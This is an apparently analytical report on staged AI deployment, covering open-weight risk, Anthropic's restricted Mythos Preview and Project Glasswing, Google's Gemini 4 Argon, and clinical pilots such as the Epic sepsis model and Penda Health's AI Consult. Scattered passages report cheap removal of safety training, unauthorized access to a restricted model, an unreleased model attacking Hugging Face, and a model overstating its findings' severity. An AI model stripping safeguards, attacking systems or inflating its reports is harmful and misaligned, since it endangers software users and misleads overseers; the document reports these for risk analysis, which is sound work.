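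A simple interface can matter more for access than price or the availability of a model's weights. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of apps that let people operate image models with a few buttons. People have used these apps to make sexual images of others without consent, and both the users and the victims have included children. The apps made this capability available to people who could not have run the underlying model themselves.

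A price cut, a free tier or an easier app widens access, so a deployer should require the same evidence before introducing one as it would before opening the system to a new group of users.

### The dispute over open weights

Open weights allow outside scrutiny that an API rarely does. A researcher with the weights can study a model's internal activity, repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, and publish the results without asking the developer. Open weights also give users independence. A clinic with its own copy needn't worry about a supplier raising the price or cutting it off, and a firm in a small country can build a product without depending on an American company. Solaiman emphasizes that power becomes concentrated when a few rich companies decide who may use the best systems.

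The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. Release also undermines the testing done before it, because people go on to use altered copies that the developer has never seen. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. A good safety score for the original is little evidence that such a copy is safe.

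Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new knowledge, so the danger depends on what the model can already do. The useful measure is marginal risk, which is how much more harm people could do with an open model than with the tools they already have. Those tools include search engines, older open models and closed models whose safeguards people can evade. An open model adds little risk when many others can already do the same things, but the first one with a dangerous new ability may add a lot.

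In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended building the capacity to monitor open-weight models and to act as they improve. Toh and Jain, writing in September 2026, want open weights for less capable systems but not for the most capable. Their case relies heavily on evidence that people can remove safeguards cheaply, which shows that misuse is possible but not how much of it happens.

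Cybersecurity makes the added risk in 2026 more concrete. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that one of its closed models could find serious flaws in major software. If open models stay 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, as the Singapore Consensus estimated, some with similar skill should appear between July 2026 and April 2027. Both attackers and defenders would benefit. Staff at Hugging Face, for example, had to use an open model for defense when commercial ones refused to help. Which side gains more depends largely on how many flaws defenders have fixed by the time these open models appear.

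### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced that model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It gave a group of organisations access to the model for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and reports that more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

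Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at finding software flaws to its general coding ability. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, independent software developer Simon Willison accepted the case for restricting the model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic withheld most details to keep attackers from exploiting unpatched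 flaws, so outsiders can't check the total.

The work on open-source software is easier to track. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects, many of which rely on volunteers for fixes. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded its earlier figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The candidates in the November column include flaws that other Claude models found.

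| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. Some of the 4,458 are probably not real flaws, because Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. The count also excludes some repairs that maintainers did not announce.

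Anthropic says people are now the bottleneck, because someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report and design a repair. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by that route.

The model also overstated how serious its findings were. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap about five months into the project. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

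Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at that time, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, which may explain part of the difference. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that the company was asking people to trust it.

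Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, restricting it protected very little, since attackers could already use something as good. Anthropic concedes that publicly available models can find many flaws, but says they miss the subtlest ones and are worse at turning a flaw into a working attack. Some outside evidence supports the claim about working attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. The restriction therefore probably did more to stop attackers from exploiting flaws than from finding them.

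### Outsiders who got in

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a few people in a private online chat group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the first day of the restriction, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly used it regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access more than two weeks later. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected.

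David Lindner, the head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable. Although only 40 companies were on the list, he thinks thousands of their employees probably had access. He also said, without offering evidence, that China must already have the model.

Unlike Stability AI, Anthropic could still cut off the outsiders' access, because they were using a hosted model and not a copy of the weights. But it had to know about them first, and the news reports suggest it wasn't monitoring that route closely enough. A developer that restricts a model to named organisations should check for use it can't match to an approved person, including use through suppliers.

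### Wider access to Mythos

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join the project. They included power, water and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

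Anthropic also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released two versions of a newer model, according to the unofficial guide mythos.one. Fable 5, the public version, passed high-risk requests to a less capable model, while Mythos 5 relaxed some of those safeguards for trusted partners. The US government then ordered all access to both suspended under export controls. By 1 September an updated version, Fable 5.1, was generally available.

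Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Glasswing began. Software makers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, so the Glasswing partners' lead over the public was shorter than the time they might need to fix a single flaw. The safeguards on Fable 5 were supposed to keep attackers from catching up.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google combined a short delay with a lasting restriction. On 2 September 2026 it launched the Fairwind Program, which gives selected defenders its strongest cybersecurity tools. More than 650 partners were taking part, including national cyber authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence*. Partners may give the tools only to their internal security teams, must protect accounts with measures such as a second login step, and may not resell or share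 access.

On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most advanced model, and gave it first to Fairwind partners. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that these partners and Google's own teams would get a version without the usual limits on cybersecurity work. Google said it was using feedback from early testers to adjust the limits for everyone else. It was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access to models.

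Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on 13 October. People on the free plan still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Google also planned to add hundreds of partners to Fairwind.

Thirteen days may be enough to find obvious weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but it is too short for most software repairs. Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, but did not say whether anyone had fixed it. The defenders' main advantage after 13 October was therefore access to the less restricted version, which Google can keep from the public as long as its safeguards work.

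### When a head start helps defenders

Anthropic and Google both say they are giving defenders a "head start." The skill used to find flaws and fix them can also be used to find flaws and attack them, so releasing the model to everyone at once starts a race between defenders and attackers. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while defenders have to fix nearly all the serious ones, and repairs take time. Letting defenders begin earlier should leave attackers with fewer flaws to exploit.

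Let *L* be the defenders' head start, the time from when they get the model until attackers get something comparable. For a given flaw, let *r* be the time from then until the software's maintainer receives a confirmed report, *p* the time to write a patch, and *u* the time until a user installs it. The head start protects that user from the flaw only if *r* + *p* + *u* < *L*.

Suppose reporting a flaw takes 30 days, patching it takes 14 and installing the patch takes 60, for a total of 104 days. A six-month lead would be long enough, but the nine weeks between Glasswing and Fable 5 would be too short if attackers could get past the safeguards on the public version. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. That figure presumably covers only flaws that maintainers have already patched, so the average across all serious flaws, including the harder ones, is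 likely to be longer.

A better model shortens the search for flaws, but the formula leaves out search time because searching is no longer the slow part. A flood of findings can lengthen *r* and *p*, since each report waits behind the others. Defenders would gain more from sorting the reports by severity and paying maintainers than from another ten thousand candidate flaws. Models can also help write patches. Anthropic says customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in code they owned and could change without asking a volunteer.

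Installing patches may be the hardest part to speed up. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so it can put users who haven't installed it in more danger. Anthropic notes that a large share of real harm comes from publicly known flaws that only some devices have patched. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. A large bank can test and install them quickly, but a small hospital with one technician may fall behind.

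How long the lead lasts depends mostly on what others do. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Google was restricting Argon less than four months later, which suggests that the shorter estimate was closer, though neither company has published a direct comparison of Argon with Mythos Preview. The lead ends when someone publishes comparable weights, steals them, or finds a reliable way past the safeguards on a public version, so a rival model does not end it if access to that model is also restricted.

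A company can't know that date in advance, so it should plan for a short lead and start with the repairs that protect the most people. It should also publish how many patches users have installed, where it can find out. Anthropic's dashboard only counts patches that maintainers have released.

### Chosen firms and their competitors

Restricted release gives the chosen organisations an advantage over their rivals. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the Glasswing launch partners, sell security products, and a smaller competitor would have had to compete for the same customers without the model. Because Mythos Preview is good at general coding, a partner's engineers could also learn to use it before anyone else. Anthropic and Google decided for themselves who qualified. Solaiman warned in 2023 that a developer that restricts access still makes decisions that concentrate power.

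Supporters can reply that these companies maintain software that billions of people use, so their fixes protect many outsiders, including their competitors' customers. This is a good reason to choose Microsoft or the Linux Foundation as partners, but a weaker reason to let partners use the model for ordinary product work. A developer could forbid such work and check its logs for violations.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access, with the most capable systems available only to vetted organisations. They want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, to define the tiers and oversee access. That would reduce favouritism, but the lead may end before an institute can approve 150 organisations. A developer could adopt part of this approach immediately by publishing its criteria, accepting applications and giving reasons for refusals.

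### Countries and small organisations that wait

All of Project Glasswing's named launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Organisations from more than 15 countries joined two months later, but most countries are still left out. Parts of the US government also had to wait. Tech Brew (2026) observed that the private chat group got Mythos Preview before CISA, the federal agency responsible for defending civilian networks.

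Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will eventually need the best cybersecurity tools. After the June expansion, it had about 200 partners, at most 0.2% of that total. Lindner expects smaller companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks because they may not be able to keep up.

Small organisations benefit when their suppliers have the model, which is the usual argument that they don't need it themselves. When the maintainers of a widely used encryption library fix a flaw, a clinic in Peru benefits as soon as it installs the update. But the update doesn't fix flaws in the booking system that a local programmer wrote for the clinic. Anthropic and Google sell or give away weaker tools that could scan that system. Google also says it has committed $36 million to 35 American cyber clinics, which support more than 1,250 hospitals, school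 districts and local utilities. Similar support abroad would help those still waiting for access more than admitting a few more large companies would.

Withholding access from everyone would be more equal, but it wouldn't make the clinic any safer. The complaint therefore applies much more strongly to how the developers chose the first groups and how slowly they widened access than to early access for defenders.

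### The gap between internal and public systems

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced Glasswing. During those weeks, nearly everyone making plans or laws about AI was judging it by weaker systems.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the AI Futures notes blog, argues that gaps between a company's own use of a model and its public release are dangerous. Its main concern is AI systems that build their own successors. If a company uses a model with harmful goals to design the next one, those goals may carry over, and a safety check just before public release comes too late. People outside the company also can't respond to abilities they have never seen, and the few who control the best system gain power over everyone else. The post recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and its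 own use of the model.

The post's author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but finds the effect over one to five years unclear, since wider access also lets more people build defences and a long delay can end in a sudden jump in the capabilities available to the public. The author thinks the biggest drawback of early release may be that rivals could use the model, or copy its outputs, to speed up their own research, but on balance still tentatively favours release.

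Soon afterwards, an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, which supports part of this argument. The attack also makes the post's low estimate of the danger from Mythos-level models look less reliable, although breaking into one company is far less serious than the global catastrophe the author had in mind.

Developers can narrow the gap in knowledge without giving everyone full access. They can announce a new model when staff start to use it, publish its test results and let independent evaluators examine it. According to the post, a small group of outsiders probably cannot replace public use, because many abilities become clear only when large numbers of people try a system. Releasing one model with two sets of safeguards, as Anthropic and Google have done, largely addresses this problem. The public can see what the model does in law, science or ordinary programming, so the remaining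 gap in knowledge is mostly in the areas where misuse would be worst.

That compromise depends on working safeguards, and Anthropic said it didn't have them when it first restricted Mythos Preview. Releasing the model soon after training, as the post proposed, would have given attackers access by about the end of February, before the Glasswing partners had patched any flaws with its help.

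## Trying the system in the place where it will be used

A developer can choose which organisations get a system, but each organisation still has to find out whether the system works for its own staff and the people they serve. In a clinic, that can depend on how many patients arrive each day, what equipment is available and who will answer an alarm at night. Two medical tools, meant to warn clinicians about something they may have missed, show how much these local conditions matter.

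### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only about 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

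The researchers also measured discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The Epic model scored 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 the company had reported.

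Even correct alerts often went to doctors who were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 patients to find one whose treatment they could have sped up.

Part of the gap between the two AUCs came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. Results also varied between hospitals, so a good result at one was weak evidence that the model would work well at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests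 of the same model.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that the old version did badly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order comes too late to help much. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

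Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it to their own patients. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. But when they set it to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

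The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour of a visit without a blood count. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test. The model caught 60% of the rest, or only about 42% of all cases. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends clinicians' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as they work, to check for mistakes. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge, though they can still reject the advice.

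An earlier version, which ran only when someone pressed a button, was used in about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic and, in January 2025, gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. Its abstract gives 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 of the visits.

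The first month was an introductory period with some training. In March Penda began coaching clinicians and giving them regular feedback. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made each kind of error than those without it.

| Kind of error | Introductory period | Period of coaching and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
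| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the second period, the tool prevented a treatment error in about one in 14 visits. The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. In the introductory period, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough that chance could explain them.

The main reason seems to be that clinicians at first took little notice of the alerts. AI Consult ran silently for the clinicians who didn't have access, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then got respected clinicians to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

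Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. During the introductory period, Penda also rewrote prompts that produced unhelpful alerts and fixed software that was too slow for busy clinics. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods also overlap. Because the physicians judged only the written notes, which were longer in the group with the tool, some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping rather than care.

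Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

### The 2026 trial

A more independent trial, with funding from the Gates Foundation, measured patients' health directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed the officers' patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had suffered from a missed diagnosis.

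Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The mix of clinics differed greatly between the two groups. After adjusting for this and for differences between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and a smaller benefit remains possible. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

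Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but this time they had no extra incentives to use it. In 1,000 cases with red alerts, they followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, so low uptake may have hidden some of the benefit. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so many clinicians in the comparison group had probably already used the tool and learned from it.

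Some benefits could also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. She said that on any other day she would have sent the child home. If she had, he might have seemed no worse two weeks later, and his case would not have counted as a failure in the trial.

The Kenyan evidence supports using such a tool to reduce errors in notes, provided that managers work to get staff to use it. The evidence doesn't yet show that the tool will make patients healthier.

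### Running the system silently on local cases

A deployer should start with a silent trial, in which the system runs but staff don't see its output. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, on new patients. These patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and their images came in a different format. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. If the hospital had gone straight to live use, its doctors would have been getting random advice.

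Before the trial, the deployer should write down what counts as a case and who will decide, ideally experienced staff who can't see the system's output. Otherwise the dispute over billing codes may recur. The deployer should also record when each alert came, because an alert helps little if the doctor has already acted. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends comparing results across groups of patients and testing difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that there is no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare, so deployers have to work out many of the details themselves.

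The method also works outside medicine and for updates to existing systems. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested new versions of software for simulated robots and found that silent running revealed 40% of the faults that isolated tests had missed.

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to a system. Penda discovered how slow its tool was in practice only by watching clinicians use it. If the system works, withholding its alerts can also lead to preventable deaths. In Penda's first study, AI Consult silently raised several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have access to the tool, and the patient died. Korom and colleagues judged that the alerts might have prevented the death. A silent trial should therefore last no longer than necessary, and the deployer should decide beforehand whether someone may pass a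 life-threatening alert on to the clinician.

### Why most alerts can be false

The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose a sepsis tool raises an alert for 60% of patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who don't. The table shows what happens with 1,000 patients in three wards.

| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
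|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 60 | 90 | 60% |
| 50 (5%) | 30 | 95 | 76% |
| 10 (1%) | 6 | 99 | 94% |

The tool is equally good at recognising sepsis in all three wards, but a higher proportion of its alarms are false in the last one because so few patients there have sepsis. A hospital that tried the tool in intensive care, where 10% of patients had sepsis, could be badly disappointed when it extended the tool to a ward where 1% did. Before widening access, a deployer should redo this calculation for the next group of patients.

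The tool's accuracy also varies from hospital to hospital. Of the visits Wong and colleagues analysed, 4.1% at Michigan involved sepsis, compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. By the table, MetroHealth should have had the larger share of false alerts, but 80% of its alerts were false, compared with 87% at Michigan. The model wrongly flagged about 17% of patients without sepsis at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth, probably because Michigan treats more complicated illnesses. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* similarly reports that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. A deployer needs local figures for both how common the condition is and how often the model is wrong.

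### Setting the threshold

Lowering the score that triggers an alert catches more cases but adds false alarms. The right threshold depends on the local benefit of a correct alert, *B*, and the local harm of a false one, *H*. If *p* is the chance that a patient with a given score has the condition, an alert is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose a hospital thinks that catching one case of sepsis early is worth 19 needless checks. It should raise an alert whenever the chance of sepsis is above 5%. If each check takes a nurse away from very sick patients, so that an early catch is worth only four checks, the threshold rises to 20%. The hospital can use the silent trial to find which score corresponds to the chosen threshold. An NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung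 cancer detection* used its silent trial to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

The deployer should then count how many alerts the threshold would produce on a busy shift. If staff can't answer them all, a false alarm does more harm than the hospital assumed, because it may delay the response to a real one. Penda had this problem when its tool raised red alerts for gaps in patients' histories. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed clinicians' work too much, so Penda made the tool more lenient.

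### The first live cases

Live use should begin with a few trained staff and a supervisor who reviews the alerts daily and can switch the system off. Before its 2025 studies, Penda had reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from the earlier version and found no harmful advice. That result justified a larger trial but did not show that harmful advice was rare. In the 2026 trial, experts rated 42 of 1,000 responses with red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

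Training should use real local cases, including some where the system was wrong, and it may have to change how people work. Some of Penda's clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so the tool's warnings came too late. Penda taught them to type during the visit. Staff need time to work this way. In the first study, the median visit took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it.

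A comparison group that works without the system, preferably chosen at random, shows what would have happened anyway. If errors fall by 10% in both groups, the system probably didn't cause the improvement. Staff from the two groups who share a clinic may learn from each other, which makes the groups more alike and the system look less useful than it is.

The deployer should also avoid judging an AI system with a similar one. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the notes in place of physicians, the measured reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to 21.5%. Clinicians who had spent weeks writing notes to meet one OpenAI model's criteria may have learned to write notes that another would rate highly. Patient outcomes are the best measure, but if measuring them would require 100,000 patients, a hospital may have to settle for counting the errors that independent experts find.

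### Staff who reject every alert, or none

Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many false or trivial warnings that they stop reading them. It can make an accurate system useless, because a correct alert looks like all the others. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period such as eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. A nurse can also check each patient before the alert goes to a doctor. Some staff may not respond even with coaching. The Penda clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved improved at first and then slipped back.

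Efforts to reduce alert fatigue can cause the opposite problem, over-reliance. Penda rewarded clinicians for resolving red alerts, which also rewards those who follow bad advice. Staff may also trust the absence of an alert too much. Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where AI Consult's final rating for treatment was green, so a clinician who stops checking once the rating is green will miss many mistakes.

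Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on such a tool for long enough may lose some of their own skill. In the first Penda study, clinicians who had the tool seemed to gain skill instead, at least over eleven weeks. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning to avoid mistakes before it warned them.

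A deployer can detect both problems by having experts review a sample of alerts and recording separately how often staff follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. The overall acceptance rate is not enough, because staff who accept 80% of the advice may be judging it carefully or following it without question.

### When the local population changes

An alert threshold may no longer suit a hospital when its patients change. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 American hospitals, even though cancelling planned operations had left them with fewer patients. Staff got the extra alerts when they had the least time to deal with them. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes what happened as "dataset shift", a change in the cases a model receives.

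Smaller changes can do similar damage with less warning. A hospital might open a cancer ward, replace its scanners or start accepting patients from a nursing home. The supplier can also change the model. After any such change, the deployer should repeat at least a short silent trial. This is easiest if the new version can run in the background while the old one stays in use. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied couldn't test both versions silently because their staff already depended on the alerts.

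## Setting the size and length of each stage

Once a system has worked for a few closely supervised users, the deployer has to decide how many people to add next and how long to wait before adding more. A stage that is too small or too short can pass without trouble even when the system would seriously harm hundreds of people a week at full scale. The right size depends on how rare the harm is and how much of it monitoring catches.

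### The rule of three

Suppose a deployer checks *n* conversations and finds no serious harm. The true rate of serious harm may still be above zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that the standard formula for confidence limits breaks down here. The formula calculates the margin of error from the observed rate, so when that rate is zero, the margin is zero too.

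Instead, the deployer can ask how high the true rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of causing harm, the probability of seeing no harm in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean conversations, for example, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about one in 1,000.

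Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. They advise using it when *n* is above 30. At 30 it gives 10%, close to the 9.5% from the full calculation. Penda Health reviewed 100 cases from its earlier tool and found no harmful advice, but by this rule the true rate could still have been as high as 3%.

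The bound is a pessimistic limit, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose a deployer tracks ten kinds of harm and sees none of them in 30,000 conversations. The bound for each kind is one in 10,000, and adding them up gives one in 1,000 for harm of any kind. But applying the rule once to all ten kinds together gives one in 10,000, because none of the 30,000 conversations involved any of them.

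If the deployer sees one harm, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if it sees two, to about 6.3/*n*. If monitoring catches only a fraction *d* of harms, the deployer should replace *n* with *dn*, because missed harms get counted as harmless conversations.

### An example with ten million users

Suppose a chatbot will have ten million users who each have five conversations a week, and one conversation in every 100,000 causes serious harm. If the company releases it to everyone, the 50 million conversations in the first week will cause about 500 serious harms. If the company starts with 1% of users, the 500,000 conversations in the first week will cause about five.

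If an average of five harms occur each week and monitoring catches one in five, the company will see one a week on average, but it may see none in a given week. When rare, independent events happen *m* times on average, the chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ. For one week *m* is 1, so the chance of seeing none is 37% and the chance of seeing at least one is 63%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the company needs to monitor for three weeks, which raises *m* to 3.

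The table gives the same calculation for other stage sizes. The last column uses the rule of three, instead of an assumed rate, to show how many harms a week a full launch could still cause if the company had seen none in three weeks.

| Share of users | Harms per week | Chance of seeing any in a week | Time for a 95% chance | Possible weekly harms at full scale after three clean weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
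| 0.1% | 0.5 | 10% | 30 weeks | Up to 5,000 |
| 1% | 5 | 63% | 3 weeks | Up to 500 |
| 10% | 50 | Over 99.9% | 2 days | Up to 50 |
| 100% | 500 | Over 99.9% | 5 hours | Up to 5 |

A company that could accept at most 50 serious harms a week at full scale would therefore need to see no serious harms for three weeks at 10% before releasing the chatbot to everyone. It should still start at 1%, because the true rate might be much worse than it expects. If one conversation in 1,000 caused serious harm, a 10% stage would harm about 5,000 people in its first week, and a 1% stage about 500.

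In every row, about 15 harms happen before the company has a 95% chance of seeing one. If the company could fix the system the moment it saw a harm, a full launch would do no more damage than a small stage and would reveal the problem within hours. Small stages protect people mainly because companies take time to respond. If the company takes a week to investigate a report and change the system, a full launch causes another 500 harms during that week and a 1% stage causes another five.

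Better monitoring would reduce the 15 harms that happen before the company has a 95% chance of seeing one, but changing the size of the stage would not. If the company caught three in five harms, that number would fall to about five, and the 1% stage could last one week.

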